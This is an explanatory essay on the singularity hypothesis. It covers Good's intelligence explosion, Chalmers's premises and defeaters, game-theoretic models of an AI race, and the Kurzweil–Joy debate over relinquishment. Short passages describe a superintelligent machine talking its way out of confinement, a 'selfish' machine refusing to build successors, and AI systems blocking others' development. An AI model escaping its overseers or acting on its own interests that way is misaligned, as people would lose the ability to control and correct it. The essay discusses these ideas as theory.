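# Would Superintelligence Emerge Regardless? The Singularity Hypothesis and What Might Stop It

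## The singularity, superintelligence and the ways either could be stopped

The technological singularity is the hypothetical arrival of intelligence greater than any human's, after which that intelligence drives progress and human forecasts fail. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the term this meaning in *Technological Singularity* (1993). Superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of systems, that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. According to the singularity hypothesis, the singularity is possible and will probably happen if technology keeps improving. Some defenders of the hypothesis also argue that nobody could prevent it, and that people would build the machines even if they fully understood the danger.

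### From von Neumann to Vinge

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero, where its value grows without limit. The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have been the first to apply the idea to human history. We know of his remark only through Ulam (1958), whose obituary of him, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, describes a conversation about ever faster technical change. This change seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam's sentence does not mention thinking machines. The sentence before it, which people rarely quote, records von Neumann's different worry that humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science. Such a loss would be one way for the acceleration to end.

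Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing, who expected in 1951 that machine thinking, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the statistician I. J. Good described how this might happen. Engineers would start with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could probably match a human baby, and for a small percentage more, the baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an explosive development in science to follow, and guessed that it would come in 1978.

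Three years later, Good (1965) condensed the argument to a few lines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and that this would more likely than not happen in the twentieth century.

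The argument concludes that there *would* be an explosion, but its premises establish, at most, that the machine *could* design a better one. Good had already noticed part of this difficulty in 1962, when he remarked that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but bet that it did not.

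Vinge, in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, dates his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" to an opinion piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. He gave a fuller account ten years later at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, naming four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers, large networks together with their users, intimate links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if this intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He quoted Good's description of an intelligence explosion at length but thought Good had missed its most disturbing consequence, that a superintelligent machine would not be anyone's tool. He read von Neumann as describing ordinary progress, whereas he considered superhuman intellect essential to the singularity. Without it, he wrote, there would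 be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

### Three senses of one word

By 2007 people used the word "singularity" so loosely that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007).

One school, following I. J. Good, uses "singularity" to mean runaway self-improvement. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong form of this idea, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, until the process reaches physical limits. Recursive self-improvement is a broader term for any use of AI systems to build more capable ones, at any speed and with or without human involvement.

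Vinge's school uses "singularity" to mean a limit to prediction. To know where a chess computer will move, you would have to play at its level, and the same should hold for anything a superhuman mind does. The image comes from black holes. The Long Now Foundation explains that light disappears past the event horizon, and that the laws of science and our ability to predict break down at the singularity inside. In his talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) said that events after the singularity are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm".

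The remaining school, which Yudkowsky associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, uses "singularity" to mean steadily accelerating change. In this view, each advance in technology speeds up later ones, and progress follows smooth curves, so a careful observer can forecast when technology will cross a given threshold.

The three ideas support one another in their mild forms, but Yudkowsky pointed out that their strong forms conflict. Extending today's curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, means predicting what Vinge thought unpredictable and assuming slower progress than Good's intelligence explosion would bring. "Singularity" also has a stricter mathematical meaning, the finite-time singularity, in which a quantity in a growth equation goes to infinity at a definite date, but superintelligence could arrive without one.

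The senses of "singularity" also differ in what it would take to stop them. Accelerating change could slow to a crawl and still produce superintelligence a century late. Human engineers could also build superintelligence gradually, without an intelligence explosion. On Vinge's definition, the singularity is the arrival of superintelligence, so it cannot prevent it. Preventing it would take a limit on the process, a disaster along the way, or a decision by people or the AI systems themselves.

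### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers recast Good's reasoning so that a critic has to say which step fails. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses three grades. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human. AI+ exceeds the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

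1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, both deliberately cautious readings. In 2010 Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over half.

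Chalmers relies mainly on brain emulation to argue that there will be AI at all. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its approximate behaviour, and that such a simulation would be AI. He also argues that because a blind process produced human intelligence, people, who can plan ahead, should be able to do so much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that intelligence may almost never evolve, and that we would find ourselves in a place where it had evolved either way. Partly for that reason, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role in *The Singularity: A Reply*.

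The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not obviously extendible, and neither is brain emulation, since beyond a certain point, copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent. Machine learning, the source of today's leading systems, is a good candidate because improving the learning algorithm or extending the training should produce a better system.

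The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's intelligence explosion, written as an induction. Suppose AI₁ is the first AI+ system, AI₀ is its creator, and δ is the gap in intelligence between them. If each system can create a successor at least δ more intelligent than itself, and does so, enough steps lead to superintelligence. This rests on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

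Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on that thesis. Suppose that superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, on some sensible scale, and that each generation improves on the last by 10 per cent. Superintelligence then arrives in 49 generations. If the gain instead halves each generation, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, every system is still better than its maker, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent above the starting level. The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised the point about shrinking gains against Chalmers, who answered that his argument fixes δ in advance. That reply is logically correct, but the dispute then becomes whether a fixed δ is realistic. Chalmers more or less grants this. He was disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, and he admitted that he had no knockdown argument that AI++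 is possible.

Another objection, from Müller's (2020) *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, is that writers such as Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to treat intelligence as a one-dimensional property without examining it at any length. Chalmers avoids this problem by requiring only a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and other capacities that rise with it. But superintelligence covers nearly every intellectual task, so whether it emerges depends on how many capacities rise together, which Chalmers leaves open.

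### Four kinds of stop

A defeater, in Chalmers's sense, is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. The definition is narrow because, if a defeater were anything that prevented superintelligence, the conclusion would amount to "there will be superintelligence unless there isn't". Good did not show that what a machine could do would actually happen, and defeaters are reasons it might not. Situational defeaters include disasters and shortages of resources. Motivational defeaters are cases where people or machines do not want to continue, or actively prevent others from doing so. Apart from defeaters, there are structural obstacles, where the capacity to keep improving is missing, and correlation obstacles, where one ability grows explosively but the others we care about do not.

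How long a stop lasts is separate from what causes it. A *delay* makes superintelligence arrive later than it otherwise would, and a *permanent stop* prevents it from ever arriving. Development *proceeds regardless* if superintelligence arrives despite whatever stood in the way, even after a very long delay. For example, a treaty that held for fifty years and then collapsed would change only the date. Most published forecasts would then be wrong, but Chalmers's conclusion could still be right because it allows for centuries.

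| What stops it | Chalmers's class | Example | What would make it permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limit on the process | Structural or correlation obstacle; for resource shortages, situational defeater | Each generation of AI gains less than the one before | The limit lies in nature, and no other method gets round it |
| A disaster on the way | Situational defeater | A nuclear war destroys the technical base | Technical civilisation never recovers |
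| A human decision | Motivational defeater | Governments forbid the research and enforce the ban | Everyone able to do the work abstains, in every later generation |
| A decision by AI systems | Motivational defeater | AI+ systems decline to build successors | No capable system ever breaks ranks |

Of the possible obstacles, a real limit on intelligence is the most likely to be permanent, because nobody has to enforce it. Chalmers doubts that humans are near such a limit, since it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop there. He is more worried about diminishing returns, but he replies that small differences in ability can produce large differences in what people design. For example, Turing gave the world the computer, which an average person would not have done. The example is suggestive, but it covers only one step at the human level, and the argument needs dozens of steps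 above it.

A limit may also affect only one source of progress. In 1993 Vinge pictured such a limit, with hardware progress flattening in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates three feedback loops through which AI might speed up its own progress: better software, better chip technology and greater chip production. If the software loop were too weak to produce runaway progress on its own, software and chip technology together might still do so after a longer delay.

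Chalmers could not rule out a global war that ended technical progress before AI or AI+, or a catastrophe caused by AI systems themselves. After any disaster short of a final collapse, the survivors can start again.

Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, although he found it "far from obvious" that there would be any defeaters at all. Most people might stop wanting to build AI+ as it came closer, or governments might use legal, financial or military means against those who still wanted to. He was not sure that such prevention could succeed indefinitely. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try, because holding back would make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. This is the opinion of one military audience, but a decision not to build AI+ would have to keep withstanding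 the competitive pressure they described.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a machine that would watch for attempts to build further AI+ and block them until people understood the risks better. Chalmers doubted that it would achieve even this delay, because a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary system of equal intelligence. A more intelligent ordinary system would probably exist by the time the nanny was ready.

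AI systems might also stop the process themselves. Designers might make AI+ systems disinclined to create successors, or the systems might work out that successors were against their interests, as Good's selfish machine did. They might even be able to prevent anyone else from continuing. Vinge's singularity would then have begun, because minds above the human level would already exist, but full superintelligence would still not follow. An obvious objection is that a single AI+ eager to build something greater would be enough to restart the process. Chalmers thinks that may well be right if the eager system comes first. If it comes later, the others may be able to contain it.

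### Possible, inevitable, undeterred

People who say that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does are usually making three claims: that it is possible, that it is inevitable, and that knowing the danger will not deter its makers.

The possibility claim concerns nature and engineering, and it has divided those who looked at it closely. Of the 26 commentaries on his article, Chalmers counted about four that fully endorsed the view that a singularity is likely, about eleven that were sympathetic, three that were mildly sceptical and seven that rejected the idea. Only three of those seven engaged with his premises in detail. Missed forecasts are only weak evidence against the claim. Good's forecast date of 1978 passed without superintelligence, as did the rest of the twentieth century, but that doesn't establish whether it is late or will never arrive.

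Inevitability is a much stronger claim, since it requires all four kinds of stop to fail permanently. Chalmers never makes it, and his conclusion keeps the qualification "absent defeaters". Vinge was more careful in later years than his reputation suggests. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he called the singularity "not at all a sure thing" but the most likely non-catastrophic scenario, which leaves catastrophe as an alternative. Two years later, according to Brand in *Non-Singularity scenarios*, he still considered it the most likely outcome of the next few decades.

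The claim about deterrence concerns how people behave, so it could be true even if superintelligence is impossible and frightened engineers keep trying to build it without success. If superintelligence is possible and the claim is true, fear won't lead people to stop it, but technical limits, disasters, the choices of AI systems or human decisions made for other reasons still might. The claim could also be false and superintelligence could still arrive, because alarmed governments that were willing to act did so too late or failed to agree. In 1993 Vinge combined all three claims when he argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, and he gave the competitive advantage of automation as the reason.

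## Vinge's 1993 argument that no government could prevent it

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a NASA symposium in March 1993, has a short section on whether people could avoid the singularity. It begins with doubts about whether the singularity would happen at all. Vinge cited the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, who had argued against thinking machines, and then described an August 1992 workshop held by the computer company Thinking Machines. The participants generally agreed that a mind could run on something other than living tissue, but they disagreed about how much computing a brain does. One minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. The majority expected computers to catch up in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. Another minority suspected that single neurons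 did far more computing than people generally believed, and that existing computers might therefore be too weak by a factor of ten billion. Vinge wrote that if this group was right, there might never be a singularity.

He then set the doubts aside and wrote, "But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it, because the "economic, military, even artistic" advantage of each advance in automation is too compelling. Laws or customs against such advances would only ensure that someone else got them first.

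Those two sentences contain nearly all of Vinge's argument, which rests on several premises. Every advance in automation gives its owner an advantage over rivals. A law stops only those who obey it, and someone able to do the work will disobey and make the advance first. The others can foresee this, so they have no reason to stop either.

Vinge did not say who the someone else would be. If all governments were afraid, it would have to be a government that cheated or a private group that escaped its government's notice. The number of candidates depends on what the work costs. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a race between only two states, on the grounds that so few have the computing infrastructure and the talent. It is less certain that someone will go ahead anyway if there are fewer candidates.

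A ban on AI alone would also leave open Vinge's other three routes: networks, links between people and computers, and biology. He called work on the first two "intelligence amplification" and thought it was very likely a much easier route than AI. Most of the people advancing it did not recognise it as a route to superintelligence. He guessed that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. A legislature trying to block this work would have to forbid things as ordinary as better software for teams. But Vinge thought that every route except biology depended directly on better computer hardware, and he based his predicted window of 2005 to 2030 on the hardware trend. In notes he added in 2003, he wrote that biology depended on hardware too, at least indirectly. A government that could control hardware would therefore have some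 control over all four routes, a possibility Vinge did not discuss.

A more serious difficulty is that competition may not explain the last step, building a superhuman machine. Vinge argued that nobody could confine such a machine, because a mind that thought a million times faster than the people holding it would find a way to talk itself out. He also argued that rules strict enough to make it safe would make it less able, so competition would favour the more dangerous models. But if nobody can control the machine, owning it is no advantage. Competition explains why people keep automating while each step is profitable, but it explains the final step only if the builders wrongly believe they can control the result or don't recognise the step as final. Vinge thought it quite likely that they wouldn't recognise it, and imagined researchers protesting that they had only been adjusting some parameters.

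Katzke and Futerman (2024) raise the same difficulty for governments. A state might race to build superintelligence because it believes this would bring a decisive military advantage and because it puts its own survival first. They argue that these two assumptions also imply that the race is extremely dangerous, since it raises the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the machines.

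### A game with two players

A simple game shows how much of Vinge's conclusion follows from his premises. Two states, A and B, each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. A state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. The numbers are invented, and only their order and the gaps between them matter. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

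| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gains a point by racing, scoring 4 instead of 3 if B holds back and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B. Game theorists say that racing *dominates*, and they call this game a prisoner's dilemma because both players end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Both can understand the table perfectly and regret the result, but still race. The game is a fair model of Vinge's argument, and of AI companies' claim that none of them can slow down alone.

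The table assumes that each state chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. It also assumes that nobody punishes a state for racing, that racing harms only the state left behind, and that the winner keeps the prize. Vinge's claim that laws are useless depends on racing going unpunished, so that is the assumption to relax first.

Suppose that inspectors catch a racer with probability *p* and that a racer who is caught loses *F* points. Racing alone is now worth 4 − *pF*, and racing against a racer is worth 2 − *pF*. Racing was better by exactly one point in both cases, so restraint dominates once *pF* exceeds 1. Inspectors need to catch just over one racer in five if the penalty is 5 points, and more than half if it is 2. If the penalty is 1 or less, restraint doesn't dominate even if they catch everyone.

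So a law can bind unwilling people if someone can detect and penalize violations. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, wrote that there were very good arguments that banning forms of research was "an exercise in futility", and he assumed that nobody could ban secret military work on intelligence amplification. In the game's terms, he was putting *p* close to zero.

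The result also depends on who punishes. The calculation assumes that a racer is penalized even when both states race. If only the rival can punish, and a racing state does not punish, racing against a racer is still worth 2 and restraint only 1. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both stable. The strongest states are probably closer to this position, since they have no authority above them. The condition also has to hold for as long as the ban does. If better methods allow a laboratory to train the same system on fewer computers, the training becomes easier to hide, *p* falls, and the penalty has to rise or the ban will only delay development.

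### A disaster that hits both players

The plain game leaves out the danger that the governments in Vinge's hypothetical feared. Suppose now that there is no enforcement and that racing may cause a disaster that hurts both states equally, whoever caused it. The expected loss to each is 1.5 points if one state races and 2 points if both do.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | −0.5, 2.5 |
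| A races | 2.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If B restrains, A does better to restrain too, with 3 instead of 2.5. If B races, A does better to race, with 0 instead of −0.5. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are now both stable, since neither state gains by switching alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only if they all stay at their posts. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice for A if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to restrain. An expected penalty above half a point, imposed on every racer, would make restraint the better choice whatever B does, whereas the plain game needed a penalty above a whole point.

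The important assumption is that a second racer adds little danger. The first racer adds 1.5 points of expected loss, more than the one point it gains, while the second adds only 0.5. If two racing programmes were twice as dangerous as one, the loss from mutual racing would be 3, and restraint would dominate without any treaty. If the first racer added less than one point of loss and the second added no more than the first, racing would dominate again.

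In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer works through the same possibilities for recursive self-improvement. He sets the benefit of starting at 1 and the expected damage one programme does to each player at *r*. If the damage from two programmes adds up, both players start and both benefit at *r* = 1/4, they face a prisoner's dilemma at *r* = 3/4, and neither has reason to start at *r* = 3/2. If two programmes are no more dangerous than one, *r* = 3/2 gives a stag hunt. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies somewhere between these two assumptions about the damage.

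Conitzer also asks how sensible players could end up in the bad outcome. He imagines two neighbours who like candles and share a duplex that may be extremely flammable. If either lights candles, the whole building may burn, so each might as well enjoy them if the other is going to. His best explanation is that they drifted into it. They used to light tiny, harmless candles, and when the shops had only huge ones left, each still expected the other to carry on. This gradual drift fits Vinge's premise about *every* advance in automation better than a single choice does, because each earlier step was worth taking and so everyone expects everyone else to take the next.

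Roussel and colleagues offer a more detailed version for states. In their model a racing state gains speed and accepts a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. They measure the cost of a catastrophe against the value of winning safely. Take two states that are exactly level, in a contest where the winner takes everything and a small lead in capability counts for a lot. The formulas in Roussel and colleagues then give three ranges:

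- If a catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 times what a safe win is worth, mutual racing is the only stable outcome.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable.
- Above about 8.9 times, each state does best to pause whatever the other does.

If a lead in capability matters less, making the winner harder to predict, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. When one state is well ahead, it may also pause while the state behind races to catch up.

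These thresholds reverse one part of Vinge's argument. He said that even governments in deadly fear of superintelligence would fail to prevent it. In this model, such fear means that a state expects very great harm from a catastrophe, which is when pausing serves its own interest. This applies only to fear of the machine, because fear of a rival's victory raises the value of winning and so raises the thresholds.

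In the model, pausing means developing superintelligence with maximum safety, and one of the two states always ends up with it. A stable moratorium of this kind would delay superintelligence and change its character, but not prevent it. The model does not cover whether states would have an interest in abstaining for good.

The finance researcher David Tan reaches a much darker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). He assumes that the race has already begun and that the rival will deploy its system if you wait. The catastrophe then threatens you whether you deploy or not, so its harm appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The table above shows the same effect if a second racer adds no danger. Against a racing rival, A would get 0.5 by racing and −0.5 by restraining, the same one-point gap as in the game without a disaster. In Tan's model,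 a larger catastrophe deters no one and only widens the range of conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss. Tan predicts that smaller disasters would not slow the race either, because the prize for coming first would be intact. He thinks it would help to make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage, and to share the prize so that coming second is less of a loss.

Tan contrasts this with *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which studies the choice before a race begins. It finds that cooperation can be stable when the harm from a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, outweighs the advantage of moving first. The two results are compatible because danger is a much weaker reason to hold back once the other side is no longer doing so. Tan's result therefore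 counts against hopes of halting a race late, but it assumes that the rival's choice is fixed. The model does not cover a rival that would stop if you did and could check that you had.

Vinge's claim that the Singularity will happen if it can follows in the plain game. If the disaster would be large and hit both sides, the claim follows only if the race is already under way or each side expects the other to race.

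### What could stop it, according to Vinge

Vinge accepted that the singularity might not be possible. In 1993 he described one obstacle, a plateau in hardware. In the 2003 notes he said the strongest argument against the singularity was that people might build computers with enough raw power but never learn to organise the parts into a mind. He offered a half-joking law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Under this law, each thousandfold improvement in hardware would improve software by the same fixed amount.

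In his 2007 talk, Vinge described what might follow from that failure. Large software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Buyers lose interest in faster chips that nobody can exploit, manufacturers slow down, and hardware progress ends even though no physical barrier is in sight. Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and pictured elderly enthusiasts in 2040 wandering around their care homes, asking where the singularity was.

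He then sketched three long futures. In one, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War returns and may destroy civilisation. In another, a golden age, the population falls peacefully and everyone becomes well off. In the last, which he called the Wheel of Time and found much more plausible than the golden age, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. Only a disaster that nobody recovers from would stop superintelligence permanently. Even in the golden age, Vinge expected humans to become something greater, perhaps 20,000 or 50,000 years from now. None of the three futures results from a government ban. From 1993 onwards, Vinge consistently held that engineers might fail and civilisation might fall, but he did not expect anyone to succeed in forbidding the work.

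The software obstacle looks weaker now than it did to Vinge. In 2003 he named two trends to watch, progress with large software projects and in applying ideas from biology to massively parallel computers. Developers build today's leading AI systems in roughly the second way, by training neural networks, loosely inspired by the brain, on many processors at once instead of writing out the behaviour by hand. The failure that Vinge imagined for the early twenty-first century has not happened, though it is still unclear whether this method leads to superintelligence.

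He also thought people could influence how the singularity would arrive. Right after concluding that nobody could prevent it, he added, "And yet ... we are the initiators." He wrote that small things set off even the largest avalanche and that people are free to choose the initial conditions, although he admitted that the right nudge might not be obvious. In the 2003 notes he tied this freedom to speed. If the transition took decades, people could plan and experiment. If it took a few hundred hours, planning would be very hard, and the most nightmarish case would be two nations racing each other with secret projects, with all human judgement lost in the final hours. He thus feared that competition, which he thought made the singularity unavoidable, would also produce its worst form, but he drew no conclusion about restraining it. In 2005 he suggested encouraging public work on intelligence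 amplification so that human researchers could keep up, while conceding that this might not slow anything down.

### Fisher and Severini's critique

The political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini (2025) think arguments like Vinge's reflect their proponents' view of history more than the technology itself. In *Making AI Inevitable*, they trace how his case developed. In 1983 Vinge asserted that the singularity was coming but said that the process behind it could not yet be predicted and was "not important". In 1993 he added the appeal to competition and a claim about human society, that people would stop at nothing to be first. Fisher and Severini call the belief that AI will inevitably transform society "strong transformationalism" and the belief that it probably will the weak form. Vinge's later remark that the singularity was not a sure thing fits the weak form better.

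They argue that anyone who holds the strong form has to be certain about three matters that science cannot settle: whether intelligence without biology is possible and whether we could recognise it, how far ahead it makes sense to forecast technology, and whether innovations will keep outpacing the bottlenecks that hold them up. If bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, technology stagnates. If the two keep pace, progress is steady. Runaway progress occurs only if innovations multiply faster.

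These three questions are good challenges to Kurzweil's curves, but they weaken Vinge's sentence less, because it begins with "if" and they concern whether the singularity *can* happen. The step from "can" to "will" depends on how governments and companies behave. Fisher and Severini object to this step on different grounds, arguing that people who believe advanced AI is inevitable feel immense pressure to get it first. If it does become inevitable, they write, that will be largely because enough powerful competitors "have come to believe it is so". O'Sullivan (2025) adds in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in the magazine *Noema*, that the people who spread this belief also present themselves as the only ones who can keep everyone safe.

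The strength of the objection depends on the game. In the plain prisoner's dilemma, expectations make no difference, because racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. A state that stopped believing in inevitability would still race. In the game with a shared disaster, the outcome depends on expectations. A government that believes Vinge will put the chance of its rival's restraint well below one half, so it will race. Its rival will reason the same way and race too, confirming the forecast. One side's belief is enough to start the race, so general doubt about superintelligence would not prevent it if a single powerful competitor remained convinced.

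### Vinge's dates at the end of 2026

In 1993, Vinge believed that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, but it had not arrived by 2023. He also gave a more careful window that closes in 2030, four years from now, and in 2003 he still thought that window reasonable. He died in 2024, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor*.

People have been dismissing Vinge's forecast since before its window opened in 2005. In a talk summarised by Long Now (2004), the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling said that the idea was "showing its age", since it was almost 2005 and the world was still intelligible. The economist John Quiggin jokes in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026) that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always twenty years away, and reprints a review of Kurzweil that he wrote in 2005. The joke fits forecasters who keep moving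 the date, but Vinge's latest date has been 2030 since 1993.

At the other extreme, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building superintelligence. Altman's company sells the technology, but by late 2026 people with less at stake were also taking the possibility seriously. Conitzer remembers academics at a 2017 meeting avoiding all such talk. He reports that it is now very hard to find a task that AI researchers are sure AI won't manage soon. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI system to train a language model from scratch, and it did so without further guidance, then tested ways to improve the result. The new model was far weaker than the system that trained it, and Conitzer finds little direct evidence so far that an AI system can design a much better successor entirely on its own.

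The period in which Vinge predicted superintelligence would arrive has not ended, and 2030 looks less eccentric than it did when Sterling made fun of it. If superintelligence arrives by then, Vinge will have been right about the date. His claim that no government could prevent it will still be untested unless some governments have seriously tried.

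## Kurzweil and Joy on giving up dangerous technologies

Vinge dismissed laws against dangerous research in two sentences. The first full argument over whether danger could stop progress toward superintelligence came in 2000, when Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed giving up some lines of research altogether, which he called relinquishment. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the magazine *Wired*, Joy (2000) wrote that his alarm began in a hotel bar in 1998, when he heard Ray Kurzweil say that people were going to become robots or fuse with them.

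Kurzweil became Joy's best-known opponent. They disagreed about whether anyone could stop the development of dangerous technologies, but they agreed on most of the forecast. Both thought that human-level machines were possible by about 2030, and Kurzweil often defended Joy against sceptics who expected the dangerous technologies to take a century.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his confidence on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) observes that any single technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then leveling off as the method nears its limits. Engineers then switch to another method, which begins a new S-curve roughly where the old one flattened. Together, these curves produce exponential growth, in which performance multiplies by the same factor in each period.

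Kurzweil's main example is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. He plotted 49 twentieth-century machines, which used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, covers only the last of these. The number of calculations per second that $1,000 bought doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

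Kurzweil attributes the pattern to feedback. He assumes that the power of computers is proportional to *W*, the world's knowledge of how to build them, and that people add to *W* at a rate proportional to that power, because they use computers to design computers. Then d*W*/d*t* = *cW*, so *W* grows exponentially. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, at a rate *k*, the equation becomes d*W*/d*t* = *ce*^(*kt*)*W*, and the growth rate of *W* rises exponentially too. This "double exponential" is still finite at every date, so it is not a finite-time singularity.

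In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Kurzweil said that his curve ran smoothly from the 1890 US census to 1980, with no visible effect from either world war, the Great Depression or the Cold War. This is his main evidence that the trend doesn't depend on what governments do.

Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that computers will reach human-level intelligence by 2029, and since 2005 that the singularity will come around 2045. He uses the term for a later point than Vinge did, when people merge with AI and multiply their intelligence a millionfold. According to the jacket of his 2024 book, AI will pass the human level by the end of this decade and become superintelligent during the 2030s. Kurzweil therefore expects the singularity in Vinge's sense well before 2045.

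In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil writes that the world has "kept on schedule". He told Science Friday that the 2029 milestone would probably come early but that he was sticking with 2045. By March 2025, in a talk transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of his recent appearances, he was calling 2045 "a conservative estimate". Asked in October 2024 whether self-improving AI would bring a sudden explosion, he said no, and that he expected exponential growth, which would only seem like an explosion as it got faster.

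### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy worried about genetics, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. Making a nuclear weapon took rare materials, secret information and large facilities, but he expected the new technologies to need only knowledge, which would put them within reach of small groups. Their products could also copy themselves. He thought that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as those of 2000, enough for an intelligent robot, and that it would then be a small step to a robot that made evolved copies of itself.

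Joy settled on relinquishment, which meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, after considering and rejecting other options. People could leave Earth, but they might take their problems with them. They could also build defences, such as the nanotechnological immune system that the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed to hunt down runaway replicators, but Joy thought it might attack the living world it was meant to protect.

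Joy did not think fear alone would be enough. Physicists built the atomic bomb because Hitler might get one first, but they carried on after Germany surrendered, which Joy attributed mostly to momentum. A 1946 plan to hand nuclear work to an international agency failed. Joy took hope from the American decision to abandon biological weapons and the treaties that followed. He also pointed out that nobody in 2000 faced an enemy like Hitler. Habit, desire, the economic system and a competitive need to know were driving the work. He thought people could still choose otherwise if they did so before an arms race began.

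Joy gave more thought to enforcement than his critics acknowledged. He wrote that a ban is harder to verify when forbidden work is harder to tell from legitimate work. Forbidden nuclear work had been fairly easy to identify because military and commercial uses were separable and instruments could detect radioactivity. With the new technologies, companies would do most of the research, and they would do it for ordinary customers. Inspectors would need a regime like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, covering computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would have to reveal their secrets to inspectors, so governments would have to offer new protection for intellectual property. Scientists would swear something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it, even at great personal sacrifice. Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

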